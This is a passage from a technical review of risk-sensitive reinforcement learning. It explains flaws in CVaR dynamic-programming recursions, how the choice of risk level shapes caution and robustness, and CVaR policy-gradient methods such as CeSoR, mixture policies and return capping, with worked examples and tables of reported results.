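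The method was attractive because the same grid of levels from 0 to 1 works for every task, and because one run seemed to give the optimal policy for every α and every starting state. Many later papers used it.

### How the recursion can report a value that no policy has

Hau and colleagues refuted the optimality claim with a single-decision example. The episode starts in state s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. In s₂ the agent receives 10. In s₁ it can either take 0 or accept a gamble that yields −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The level is α = 0.5.

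There are two deterministic policies, and randomising between them doesn't help. If the agent takes the 0, the worst half of its episodes return 0, so CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of returns of −50 (a fifth of all episodes) and 10 (three tenths), so CVaR is −14. The true optimum is therefore 0, but the recursion gives 4.

At α = 0.5, the adversary may give s₁ any probability from 0 to 1. The table shows the mean return for three of these probabilities, after the adversary has also made the gamble as unfavourable as its remaining budget allows.

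| Adversary's probability of s₁ | Agent gambles | Agent takes 0 | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

A policy's CVaR is the lowest number that the adversary can reach against it, which is −14 in the second column and 0 in the third, so the best CVaR is 0. The recursion instead takes the lowest number in the last column, which is 4. That column lets the agent pick the better action for each choice of the adversary, but a real agent has to settle on one action in s₁ because it never observes that choice. Chow and colleagues exchanged the maximum over policies with the minimum over perturbations, and the two orders give the same answer only under a condition that fails here. A finer grid of risk levels doesn't help because the error is in the equation itself.

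In this first example the recursion gets the value wrong, but it may still pick the right action because the two actions tie at the critical level of 0.6. In the coin toss with three actions, it can't pick the right one. The safe action has the highest CVaR at running levels below 0.5, and the bold one does above 0.5, so the recursion never selects the middle action. At α = 0.5 it gives a value of 100 and picks either safe or bold. Both have a true CVaR of 0, while the middle action has a CVaR of 50. Hau and colleagues also show that higher stakes for the bold action can make the loss from the wrong choice arbitrarily large.

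The theorem of Pflug and Pichler still holds for a fixed policy, because there is no maximum over policies to exchange. If the agent always takes the middle action, the recursion correctly gives 50. The running-return method is also unaffected, because its outer problem is a maximum over w and the order of two maxima can be swapped. VaR works with a running risk level for the same reason. Hau and colleagues write VaR as a maximum over ways of dividing the level among the next states, so the maximum over policies can move inside. For EVaR, however, they found that a recursion Ni and Lai proposed in 2022 is wrong even for a fixed policy.

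### The evaluation gap

In the recursion of Chow and colleagues, a policy is a rule that picks an action from the state and the running level. Once α is fixed, each history leads to one running level and therefore one action, so the rule behaves like an ordinary history-dependent policy with a true CVaR. Godbout and Durand define the evaluation gap as the recursion's value for the rule minus this true CVaR, and they prove that the gap is never negative. The recursion can therefore overestimate a rule but not underestimate it, so a search for the highest value will tend to favour rules that the recursion overestimates.

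The gap is zero exactly when it is possible to assign a running level to every history in a way that meets three constraints, for at least one of the worst-case weightings of trajectories that attain the true CVaR:

- Risk propagation: the level starts at α and ends, on each trajectory, at α times the weight of that trajectory.
- Risk envelope: at every step, the average of the next levels under the nominal probabilities equals the current level.
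- Action consistency: the action taken at every point is the one that the rule prescribes for the assigned level.

For the coin toss at α = 0.5, value iteration produces the rule "bold if the level is above 0.5, otherwise safe". The recursion's adversary leaves the coin fair, so the level after tails is 0.5, the agent takes the safe action, and the value is the average of 0 and 200, which is 100. But the worst half of this policy's episodes all return 0, so its true CVaR is 0 and the recursion overstates it by 100. To get the true value, the adversary would have to make tails certain, and the first two constraints would then set the level after tails to 1. The rule prescribes the safe action only at levels up to 0.5, so no assignment satisfies both conditions. Within the recursion, the adversary can't make tails more likely without also causing the agent to switch to the bold action, whereas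 the real agent would still take the safe one.

If a policy ignores the running level, the third constraint has no effect, so the recursion evaluates Markov policies correctly. Some policies that use the level also have no gap. For example, the rule "middle if the level is at least 0.5, otherwise safe" has a value and a true CVaR of 50, and it is optimal at α = 0.5. Value iteration doesn't select it because 50 is less than 100. A practitioner can detect such an overestimate by simulating the finished policy and averaging the worst α fraction of its returns, but this doesn't reveal which policy would have been better.

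Godbout and Durand then used the same example to show that there may be no single policy that is best for every α. Before the toss, the safe action is best for α below 0.375, the middle action for α between 0.375 and 0.6875, and the bold action for α above 0.6875.

| Initial α | Best action after tails | CVaR | Tails episodes in the worst α | Running level after tails | Best threshold w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
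| 0.25 | safe | 0 | half of the 0s | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | middle | 50 | all of the −100s | 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.75 | bold | 133 | all of the −600s, a third of the 600s | 0.5 | 600 |

In all three rows, half of the tails episodes belong to the worst α, so the running level is 0.5. A policy that sees only the state and this level would have to take three different actions given the same inputs. No algorithm can fix this, because the inputs don't contain enough information. Godbout and Durand therefore recommend a separate policy for each α. They leave exact algorithms that use the running level for a single α to future work, and it is still unknown whether every history-dependent policy has a counterpart without a gap.

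They also describe the running-return method as restricted to one initial α, but this applies only to a policy trained from a single threshold, because the equation for D contains no α. In the last column of the table, the agent arrives at tails needing 0, 200 or 600, and the safe, middle and bold actions respectively give the smallest expected shortfall. A table of D for every b that can occur would therefore give the optimal policy at each α, but it would have to cover the wide range of b that the running risk level was meant to avoid.

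### Needless caution after good luck

The recursion can also make the agent too cautious after a good start. If the adversary gives a next state zero probability, the running level there becomes 0, which corresponds to an unlimited budget. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues, 2021) points out that the agent then plans for the worst possible outcome for the rest of the episode. This happens only when the agent has been lucky, because the adversary removes only histories that can't end in the worst α fraction.

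In their illustration, with α = 0.1, an unlucky first step has probability 0.1 and leads to a return of −10, so the CVaR is −10 unless a later action risks something worse. After a lucky first step, three actions are available. One can end at −20, which would lower the CVaR. The other two never end below −10, so the CVaR is the same for both. The recursion chooses the one with the better worst case, although the other has a higher mean.

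The remedy is to let the agent change policies at this point. Rigter and colleagues prove that switching to any policy guaranteed to finish with a return of at least the VaR preserves the optimal CVaR. Their algorithm first estimates the VaR by simulating the original policy many times, and computes the best return the agent can guarantee after each action. It then permits an action only if the return so far plus this guaranteed amount is at least the VaR, and maximises the mean among the permitted actions. The second stage therefore also needs the running return in the state.

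They compared the two versions over 20,000 episodes in each of four tasks. In the first, an agent decides how much stock to buy in each of ten periods with uncertain demand. The results for α = 0.02, converted from costs to profits, are:

| Policy for buying stock | Mean profit | Mean profit in the worst 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Original recursion | 114 | 14 |
| With the switch | 150 | 13 |
| Highest mean | 164 | −16 |

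The switch recovered about 70% of the mean profit that the original recursion had given up, with almost the same result in the tail. In a betting game at α = 0.2, it raised the mean final sum from 17 to 24, because the original policy stopped betting after a jackpot while the new one kept betting money it could afford to lose. The gain was much smaller for a car crossing Los Angeles with travel times based on real traffic data, where the mean journey at α = 0.02 fell from 167 to 164 minutes. The risk-neutral policy averaged 120 minutes, but 316 in its worst 2% of trips. Most of the extra travel time caused by caution came from choices the agent had to make before it knew whether it would be lucky.

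Rigter and colleagues assumed that the original recursion was optimal, two years before Hau and colleagues refuted this. Their method may therefore start from a policy whose CVaR is not the highest possible. The switch still can't lower the CVaR of any policy, because it replaces the rest of an episode with something that is certain to end at or above the VaR.

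## What changing the risk level does to behaviour

Lowering α can never raise the CVaR of a fixed policy, because the average then covers a worse part of the same return distribution. The effect on the best policy is less regular. Suppose an agent has to choose between a bold action, which pays 100 with probability 0.9 and −100 otherwise, and a safe action, which always pays 50. If α is at least 0.1, the worst α fraction of the bold action's outcomes consists of all the losses and some of the wins, so

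CVaR_α(bold) = [0.1 × (−100) + (α − 0.1) × 100] / α = 100 − 20/α.

The bold action's CVaR is 80 at α = 1, 50 at α = 0.4, and −100 at α = 0.1 and below. An agent that maximises CVaR therefore takes the bold action when α is above 0.4 and the safe action when it is below. Lowering α from 1 to 0.5 reduces the bold action's CVaR by 20 points but doesn't change the choice, and lowering α further below 0.4 doesn't change it either.

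Larger tasks have more switching points. If the numbers of states, actions and steps are finite, there are only finitely many deterministic policies, and Chow and colleagues note that α times the CVaR of a discrete return is a piecewise linear function of α. The best policy therefore stays the same over intervals of α and changes only at isolated points. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for entropic risk in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*. In their inventory task, a shop that can hold ten items decides how many to order in each of ten periods. Twenty policies covered the whole range of caution they searched. A robot that can choose any speed may instead slow down gradually as α falls.

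### What a given α guarantees

If a policy's CVaR at level α is at least c, then the fraction of its episodes that return less than c is smaller than α. Otherwise every return in the worst α fraction would be below c, and so would their average, which is the CVaR. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Zeng and Dixit, 2025) uses this fact with c = 0 to link CVaR to a robot's probability of failure.

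The guarantee depends on the CVaR the policy achieves, so training at α = 0.05 doesn't by itself keep failures below 5%. The bound is also loose. The bold action's CVaR is at least 0 only when α is 0.2 or more, so the bound guarantees that the action loses money in fewer than a fifth of episodes. It actually loses money in a tenth of them.

The other guarantee is about errors in the model and follows from the equivalence α = 1/η. The table converts α to the adversary's budget and shows what that budget allows. The last column shows how many standard deviations CVaR is below the mean, assuming normally distributed returns.

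| Risk level α | Budget η | Highest probability of a 1-in-1,000 accident | CVaR below the mean by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.2% | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1% | 1.75 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10% | 2.67 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 100% | 3.37 |

The same α can produce very different levels of caution in two tasks. At α = 0.4, the adversary can raise the bold action's chance of a loss from 0.1 to 0.25, where both actions have a mean of 50. If the chance of a loss were only 0.01, the adversary would have to multiply it by 25 to reach 0.25, so the agent would switch at α = 0.04. At α = 0.1, an agent would therefore refuse the bold action in the first task and take it in the second.

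The effect of a given α also depends on how much ordinary noise the returns contain. With normal returns and α = 0.1, a policy whose returns have a standard deviation of 2 has a CVaR 3.5 points below its mean. For a standard deviation of 20, the gap is 35 points. Removing noise from a simulator while keeping α the same usually produces a less cautious policy.

### How α compares with other settings

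Other objectives have their own caution settings. The table gives the value of each setting at which the choice changes from bold to safe for the original problem, for the same problem with every payment multiplied by ten, and for the original payments with a loss probability of 0.01.

| Setting | Original problem | Payments × 10 | Loss probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR level α | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
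| Entropic parameter β | 0.0101 | 0.00101 | 0.029 |
| Weight λ on CVaR at α = 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | never |
| Limit on the factor at each step | 2.5 | 2.5 | 25 |

When the entropic parameter β is small, entropic risk is approximately the mean minus β/2 times the variance (*Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, 2026). The bold action has a mean of 80 and a variance of 3,600, so the approximate switch is at β = 0.0167. The exact value is lower because the approximation doesn't account for how lopsided the payments are. Because β depends on the unit of reward, a designer may have to search over several orders of magnitude. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares settings of 0.0001 and 10 on a slippery grid beside a cliff. At 0.0001, one of its algorithms behaved much like a risk-neutral learner, which prefers the short route along the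 edge.

No fixed table can convert α to β. EVaR links the two by choosing the β that maximises

−(1/β) log E[exp(−βZ)] − (1/β) log(1/α),

but the answer depends on the return distribution. Marthe and colleagues avoid the problem by computing the best policies for all β in a range and then measuring each policy's CVaR at the desired α. In the inventory task, the best of the 20 policies had a CVaR of 32.5 at α = 0.05, compared with 31.5 for the risk-neutral policy and 30.0 for one planned with a nested risk measure. The method searches only among policies that ignore the running return, which can be a serious restriction. Its best policy had a probability of about 1.3 in 100,000 of earning a quarter or less of the highest mean return. The risk-neutral policy's probability was 11 in 100,000, but a policy that used the running return reached 0.06.

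In a mean–CVaR mixture with weight λ on CVaR, the adversary can multiply a trajectory's probability by any factor between 1 − λ and 1 − λ + λ/α, so it cannot remove good outcomes entirely when λ is below 1. At λ = 1/6 and α = 0.1, the upper limit is 2.5, the same as for pure CVaR at α = 0.4. If the loss has a probability of 0.01, the bold action scores higher even under pure CVaR at α = 0.1, so no value of λ makes the agent switch.

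A limit on the probability factor at each step matches a CVaR budget only in one-step problems like this one. Minimax training for robots often limits a physical quantity instead, such as the force an adversary may apply at each step. Engineers can measure force in newtons and compare it with the wind or collisions they expect. But there is no general way to convert a force limit to α, because the effect of a push depends on the robot's situation. An adversary that applies forces can also cause falls that have zero probability under the nominal model.

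### When more caution reduces robustness

A robust policy keeps a high return when conditions change. Caution can make a policy more robust with little loss in average performance. In Chow and colleagues' displaced-obstacle test, the cautious policy's average discounted cost on successful runs was 4% higher than the risk-neutral policy's. But beyond some point, more caution can make a policy do worse under changed conditions.

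Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, studied an adversary that falsifies the agent's observations without changing the environment. The total size of the errors over an episode can't exceed a budget ε. For each trained policy, they computed a certified return, which is a lower bound on its score that is meant to hold with 99% confidence for any errors within the budget. They added random noise to the policy's observations, which limits how much a small error can change the probabilities of trajectories. They then calculated the lowest score over all trajectory distributions within that limit.

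They trained policies with exponential utility, the objective behind entropic risk, at several values of β, and compared them with a risk-neutral policy. They use negative β for caution, but this report reverses the sign. The tasks were landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander), with added noise of standard deviation 0.05, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), with 0.2, and maintaining a machine that wears out, with 0.5. In Lunar Lander, they tested budgets between 0 and 1 and scored each policy by its mean return and by exponential utility at β = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.

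In Lunar Lander, the certified mean return rose as the training β went from 0.3 to 0.7, then fell at 0.8. Risk-averse training generally gave higher bounds than risk-neutral training, especially for large budgets. The same rise and fall appeared in CartPole and the machine task, and in the risk-averse scores. So moderate caution in training worked better even for a designer who wanted a risk-averse result.

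Li and colleagues explain the pattern with the machine task. A planned repair costs 2, and a repair after the machine has reached its worst condition costs 5. The best policy is to repair the machine once its wear passes a threshold, and risk aversion lowers that threshold. A lower threshold makes breakdown less likely when a false reading leads the agent to underestimate the wear. If the threshold is too low, the agent keeps paying to repair machines in good condition.

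The derivation of these bounds assumes that the adversary changes only the first observation, although in the stated problem it may falsify every observation. The bounds therefore cover the later consequences of one early error but not new errors at later steps. The values 0.7 and 0.8 also apply to rescaled rewards, so they don't indicate what β should be in another task.

One general reason to expect a peak is that a test with a fixed limit on change has its own best degree of caution. If the test takes the lowest mean return within a KL limit, the score is EVaR, and Marthe and colleagues cite a result that the policy with the highest EVaR also maximises entropic risk at some particular β. Training at a higher β prepares the policy for larger changes than the test contains, and the policy gives up some return in every episode for this protection. Li and colleagues used distance measures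 other than KL to limit the change, so the result supports their finding only by analogy.

Caution can also make an agent rely on something that the model wrongly treats as certain. The CVaR adversary can't lower the value of the safe action, because that action always returns 50 in the nominal model. If the safe action actually returns −100 in three episodes out of ten, its mean return is 5, while the bold action still averages 80. Lowering α below 0.4 then makes the agent switch to the safe action, even though it is the worse choice.

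A third cause may be the learning process itself. In *DRL-ORA*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small simulated drone to fly around obstacles at fixed risk levels of 0.5 and 1. They ran 500 test flights for each of three numbers of obstacles. The more cautious drone collided more often in all three cases. With the most obstacles, it collided in 32% of flights, compared with 25% for the less cautious one. This may be because a cautious learner explores less and so learns less about how to avoid obstacles.

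### Choosing a level

Designers often choose α by convention or by trial. Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, describe 0.25 as a common choice. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) uses 0.3 as a compromise between satisfying its safety constraints and keeping the problem solvable.

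α is easier to interpret as a tolerated failure rate. If a delivery company accepts that 5% of trips earn less than c, it can train at α = 0.05 and then check that the CVaR is at least c. This assumes that the simulated probability of failure is accurate. If the simulator may understate the probability of any whole trajectory by a factor of up to κ = 2, the company should train and check at α/κ = 0.025 instead.

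A designer can also set α from an estimate of model error alone. Suppose a robot crosses one aisle per trip, and the true chance that a person steps out is at most twice the simulated chance. If no other event is more than twice as likely as in simulation, then η = 2, and setting α = 1/η = 0.5 protects the mean return. If the robot makes eight independent crossings per trip, meeting a person at every one could be 2⁸ = 256 times as likely as in simulation, so α falls to about 0.004. The ratio must hold for every possible trajectory, which makes it hard to estimate because data on rare trajectories are scarce.

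The remaining option is to train policies at several levels, test them in simulators with altered friction, masses or sensors, and keep the best. This needs no estimate of a trajectory's probability, but it assumes the altered simulators resemble the real conditions. Zeng and Dixit doubt that a designer can know in advance whether they do, and expect any preset level to be miscalibrated. Schubert and colleagues trained simulated robots while varying friction and mass by up to 20%. Among the fixed levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the lowest worked best for a four-legged robot and the highest for a one-legged hopper.

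Validation also needs enough test runs. In another experiment, Schubert and colleagues planned a route past lava under a light south wind and then changed the wind. The best α was 0.5 in a stronger south wind, 0.1 in a north wind and 0.9 in an east wind. They concluded that users couldn't easily identify the right α, but they ran only 100 episodes per level. In the east wind, failure rates ranged from 34% to 49% around a mean of 44%, and chance alone would produce a gap of that size among about ten equally good policies. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about which α suits which wind.

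*RVPO* (2026) has a similar difficulty in language-model training. As its risk coefficient rose from 0.25 to 10, the best score on a medical benchmark was 0.207, 0.171, 0.194, 0.225, 0.241 and 0.202. Each setting had one training run, so the paper reports the comparison between methods separately, with five runs for each selected setting.

*Residual-Guided Lightweight Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Aware Trajectory Selection* (2026) adds a limit on how much caution may reduce performance. Its method ranks candidate vehicle trajectories by a learned score and by predicted collision risk, then combines the two ranks. Its developers chose a risk weight of 0.25 by testing on training scenes held out from fitting, subject to a minimum accuracy, and kept it fixed for the final evaluation.

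### Adapting caution during training

Some methods change the risk level α as the agent learns. One common schedule starts near the mean and gradually lowers α to make early training easier. In a pole-balancing task, Wu and colleagues instead raised α from 0.1 to 0.9 and then lowered it back to 0.1, which did better than every fixed level they tried. *DRL-ORA*, their method for adjusting α automatically, trains several value estimates in parallel and uses their disagreement to measure what the agent hasn't yet learned. For each state and action, it looks for the α at which the risk score of this disagreement has changed least during training so far. Because this α applies to disagreement between the estimates, and the method is neutral towards chance in the return, α doesn't correspond to a worst fraction of episodes.

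With the most obstacles, *DRL-ORA* raised the drone's success rate to 64%, from 52% at a fixed risk level of 1, but collisions also rose, from 25% to 28%. The improvement came from flights that would otherwise have neither arrived nor crashed. A variant that used a quantile instead of CVaR succeeded in 52% of flights.

Zeng and Dixit keep α fixed within each training run but adjust the minimum CVaR that the policy must meet. They train a four-legged robot to maximise mean return subject to this minimum, with a penalty weight that grows while the policy misses it. After every batch, they set the new minimum to 0.3 times the current VaR plus 0.7 times the old minimum. VaR is never below CVaR, so once returns settle, the policy will normally keep missing the minimum and the weight will climb to its cap. The objective is then the mean plus a fixed multiple of CVaR, so the cap and α together determine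 how cautious the policy is. They train policies at several values of α, and the robot chooses among them by trying them after deployment.

*Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* (2025) takes the sequence of risk levels as given and measures its variation as the sum of the absolute changes in α. The schedule from 0.1 to 0.9 and back has a variation of 1.6, however many steps it takes.

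## Policy gradients computed from the worst episodes

Dynamic programming needs a model of the environment and a table of values, which is impractical for large tasks. Policy-gradient methods instead run the policy and adjust its parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, in small steps that raise the objective. For the mean return, the direction of each step comes from the formula

∇E[Z] = E[(Z − b) · S], with S = ∇ log π(a₀ | s₀) + ∇ log π(a₁ | s₁) + …

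Moving θ in the direction of the score function S makes an episode's actions more likely. The update makes those actions more likely if the episode's return is above the baseline b, and less likely if it is below. Any constant works as b, because S averages zero over all episodes, but a good choice reduces noise. The agent doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, because the formula doesn't contain them.

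### The gradient of CVaR

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the corresponding formula for CVaR. Let f(z) be the probability density of the return and q its α-quantile. By definition,

∫ f(z) dz = α and ∫ z f(z) dz = α · CVaR,

where both integrals run from the lowest return up to q. A change in θ alters both f and q. Differentiating the two equations gives

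0 = ∫ ∇f(z) dz + f(q)∇q,

α∇CVaR = ∫ z∇f(z) dz + q f(q)∇q.

Using the first line to eliminate ∇q from the second leaves

∇CVaR = (1/α) ∫ (z − q)∇f(z) dz = E[(Z − q) · S | Z ≤ q].

The last step replaces ∇f/f with the score S, which has the same average over all episodes with a given return. Each update then takes four steps:

1. Run the current policy for N episodes.
2. Sort the returns and take the one at position αN, rounded up, as the estimate of q.
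3. Keep the episodes that return q or less, and multiply the score of each by R − q, where R is its return.
4. Add up the results, divide by αN, and move θ a small step in that direction.

For the delivery robot's ten returns and α = 0.25, the estimate of q is the third-lowest return, 30. The episode that returned −40 gets a weight of −70, the one that returned 10 gets −20, and the other eight get 0. No weight is ever positive, so the update makes the actions of bad episodes less likely, and other actions become more likely only because probabilities must add up to 1.

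The baseline can't be an arbitrary constant here. S averages zero over all episodes but not over the worst ones, because a change in θ can make bad outcomes more or less common. If every return is positive and the designer leaves out the baseline, each of the worst episodes has a positive weight, so the update reinforces the actions that led to it. Tamar and colleagues work out the error for a normally distributed return with mean θ and standard deviation 1, at α = 0.5. The correct gradient is 1, because CVaR rises exactly as fast as θ. Without the baseline, the formula gives 1 − 0.8θ, which has the wrong sign when θ is above about 1.25. (Their own result has the sign of the error reversed, but its size is the same.)

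The estimator is biased because it uses the quantile of the batch instead of the true quantile. Tamar and colleagues prove that the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. They also prove that training converges to a local optimum if the batches slowly grow and the returns vary smoothly.

Their test was a version of Tetris that awarded 1 point for clearing a single line and 16 for clearing four at once. They used α = 0.05 and 1,000 games per update, starting from a policy partly trained to maximize the mean score. CVaR training then gave a lower average score than further training for the mean, but better scores in the worst 5% of games. The CVaR-trained policy avoided deep wells, which are narrow gaps that can earn many points when filled but make the stack higher.

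### Other risk measures and constraints

The dual form leads to the same gradient and extends it to other risk measures. By the envelope theorem, the designer can hold the adversary's best factors ξ fixed and differentiate only the probabilities of the trajectories:

∇ρ(Z) = E[ξ(Z − λ) · S],

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier for the condition that ξ averages 1. For CVaR, ξ is 1/α in the tail and 0 elsewhere, and λ is q. Aviv Tamar, Yinlam Chow and two co-authors published a policy gradient for coherent risk measures in 2015. The formula needs further terms if the limits on the adversary depend on the policy's own probabilities, as a KL limit does.

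A designer may also want the highest mean return subject to a CVaR of at least c. Chow and three co-authors studied constraints of this kind in a 2018 paper. The Lagrangian form of the problem is

maximise over π the minimum over μ ≥ 0 of E[Z] + μ(CVaR_α(Z) − c).

Each training iteration moves θ along the ordinary gradient plus μ times the CVaR gradient, then raises μ if CVaR is below c and otherwise lowers it, but never below zero. For any fixed μ, the objective is a mean–CVaR mixture with weight μ/(1 + μ) on CVaR. Every episode contributes to the mean, but only those in the tail contribute to the gradient of the constraint.

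### Scarce data, flat tails and blindness to success

At α = 0.05, the CVaR gradient uses only the worst 50 of 1,000 episodes, and the one at the quantile has a weight of zero. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) puts the effective sample size for N episodes at αN, while the size of the true gradient doesn't depend directly on α. Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore requires roughly ten times as many episodes for the same precision. In a second Tetris experiment, Tamar and colleagues used α = 0.01 and 200 games per update, so the tail contained two games. They then used importance sampling, which meant changing the simulator to make bad games more common and reweighting the results to correct for this, and training converged more than twice as fast.

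More data doesn't help if the returns in the tail are all equal. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) demonstrates this with a maze in which the agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short route crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The expected loss to the guard is 6.4 points, which is less than the agent would lose to the extra steps on the long route, so the short route has the higher mean return. However, the long route has the higher CVaR at α = 0.05.

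Trained with the CVaR gradient, the agent first learned to avoid the guard. After about ten updates, the agent reached neither the guard nor the target in any of the worst 5% of episodes in most batches, and each of these episodes had a return R of −32. The quantile q was then also −32, so R − q was zero for every episode in the tail and the gradient vanished. Greenberg and colleagues call such a flat tail a tail barrier.

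The objective itself is flat at this point. As long as more than 5% of episodes return −32 and none return less, CVaR is −32 however well the other episodes go. Tamar and colleagues had suggested handling discrete rewards by adding a little noise to the return. This would make the weights nonzero, but they would depend on the noise and not on what the agent did.

Meanwhile, the agent was already finding the solution. It took the long route in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of these ever entered the worst 5%, so the updates ignored them. Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success. They prove that if a fraction β of episodes share the lowest return, and β is greater than α, the probability of escaping within n updates is at most

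n · exp(−2N(β − α)²).

For α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and 400 episodes per batch, the probability of escaping within a million updates is below 1 in 10 million. Larger batches lower this bound further, because escaping requires a batch with unusually few bad episodes.

### Lowering the risk level while sampling harder conditions

The algorithm of Greenberg and colleagues, CeSoR, begins with the mean and gradually reduces the risk level. At update m out of M, it uses

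α′ = max(α, 1 − (1 − α) · m/(0.8M)).

In the maze, with α = 0.05 and 250 updates, α′ is 0.525 after 100 updates and reaches 0.05 after 200. At first, the updates use almost every episode, including the successful ones. But with the schedule alone, the agent learned the short route, which has the highest mean. By the time α′ was low enough to discourage the short route, the agent no longer tried the long one.

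A policy trained to maximize the mean return can also be a local optimum of CVaR. In the earlier choice between a bold action (100 with probability 0.9, otherwise −100) and a safe one (always 50), the CVaR at α = 0.2 is 0 for the bold action and 50 for the safe one. But an agent that takes the safe action in a tenth of episodes has a CVaR of −15, because returns of 50 replace returns of 100 in the worst fifth. In the gradient formula, q is 100, so a safe episode has a weight of −50 and a bold one has an average weight of −20. The update therefore makes the safe action less likely. CVaR exceeds the bold action's value of 0 only when the agent takes the safe action in more than a third of episodes.

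CeSoR combines the schedule with a sampler that makes difficult conditions more common in training. In the maze, the conditions are whether a guard is present and how much the guard demands. The sampler uses the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a probability distribution to the worst cases found so far:

1. Draw a fifth of the batch's conditions from the original distribution and the rest from the sampler's current distribution.
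2. Run the policy under these conditions and find the episodes with the lowest returns.
3. Fit the sampler's distribution to the conditions in those episodes. The cutoff begins at about the worst fifth of the sampler's own episodes and stops at the α-quantile of the original distribution.
4. In the policy update, multiply each episode's weight by the original probability of its conditions divided by the sampler's probability, to correct for the oversampling.

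If the sampler could draw exactly from the worst α fraction of episodes, the variance of the gradient estimate would fall to at most α times its former value. In practice the variance falls less, because the sampler only approximates the distribution of those episodes.

| Method in the guarded maze | Mean return | CVaR at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
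| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

CeSoR learned the long route. The sampler without the schedule failed in the same way as the plain CVaR gradient, so CeSoR needed both in this maze. Greenberg and colleagues explain that the schedule exposes the agent to successful episodes while the sampler keeps it cautious. But if the correction in step 4 were exact, the sampler would not change the average gradient, and early training would still favour the short route. The sampler may help mainly by reducing noise once α′ has begun to fall, while the agent still sometimes takes the long route. CeSoR also limits the correction factors to between 1/5 and 5, which can give episodes with a guard more influence on the gradient than their true frequency warrants.

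They also tested CeSoR with α = 0.01 in two other tasks. In a driving game, the agent followed an erratic car that had a 0.2% chance of braking hard at each decision. CeSoR reduced the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes (the tail cost) by 28% compared with the baselines, while the plain CVaR gradient had a higher tail cost than ordinary training. In the other task, the agent decided how many servers to run for a website that had a surge in demand about once in 72 episodes. CeSoR's tail cost was 44% lower than with ordinary training and 17% lower than with the plain CVaR gradient. Its mean cost was 7% higher than with ordinary training but 33% lower than with the plain CVaR gradient, whose agent kept eight servers running at all times. The CeSoR agent usually ran five and added more during a surge.

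The confidence intervals on the training curves reflect differences between episodes but not between repeated training runs, so they don't show how reliably the method produces these policies. CeSoR also requires the designer to control the source of the risk during training, either through a simulator or at least by choosing the training conditions.

### Mixing in a risk-neutral policy

A driver on an empty road has no reason to behave differently from someone who cares only about average travel time. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR*, use this idea to learn from all episodes without controlling the environment. Their policy is

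π(a | s) = w(s)π′(a | s) + (1 − w(s))πₙ(a | s),

where πₙ is a risk-neutral policy, π′ is an adjustable one, and w(s) is the probability of using π′ in state s. The CVaR gradient trains π′ and w. A separate algorithm, implicit Q-learning, trains πₙ on stored episodes, including those outside the tail. Because πₙ leads the agent to rewards, fewer episodes end with the same low return, so the tail is less likely to be flat.

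In a small maze with a noisy cell on the shortest path, the cautious route differs from the risk-neutral one mainly at the start. Luo and colleagues gave the mixture a precomputed risk-neutral policy πₙ and trained it with α = 0.1. The mixture learned to use π′ near the start and πₙ further on. With the plain CVaR method, the gradient was zero for most of training, and the method never produced a reasonable policy.

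They then trained πₙ alongside the rest of the policy in four control tasks, with ten runs per method. In Lunar Lander, where they added large random rewards for landing on the right, the mixture landed on the left more often than a risk-neutral learner and had a similar return. In two simulated walking tasks, HalfCheetah and Ant, the mixture moved away from a region with noisy rewards, while the plain CVaR gradient left the robot near its starting point. The plain method learned to avoid the noisy region in a pole-balancing task. The walking tasks used α = 0.2 and 15 episodes per update, so the tail had only three episodes, one of them with zero weight. The mixture can therefore learn from very small batches, but the comparison doesn't show that the plain method would fail with larger ones.

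How the designer trains πₙ also matters. When Luo and colleagues trained it in advance for Lunar Lander and then froze it, the final policy was less cautious. They suggest that πₙ had too little training on states along the cautious route. In a version of the driving game with α = 0.05, the mixture beat the plain CVaR gradient but did slightly worse than CeSoR, which could control the leading car. If a task requires caution almost everywhere, πₙ helps little.

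### Capping the returns

Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, keep every episode but lower any return Z above a cap C to C, so the objective becomes the mean of min(Z, C). They prove that if C equals the VaR of the policy with the highest CVaR, then any policy that maximises the mean capped return also has the highest CVaR.

The proof splits each policy's episodes into the worst α fraction and the rest. The worst α fraction contributes at most α times the policy's CVaR to the mean capped return, and this is at most α times the CVaR of π*. The rest contribute at most (1 − α)C, because each return is capped at C. π* reaches both limits because the cap leaves its worst α fraction unchanged and all its other returns are at least C. Any other policy that maximises the mean capped return must also reach both limits, so its CVaR equals that of π*.

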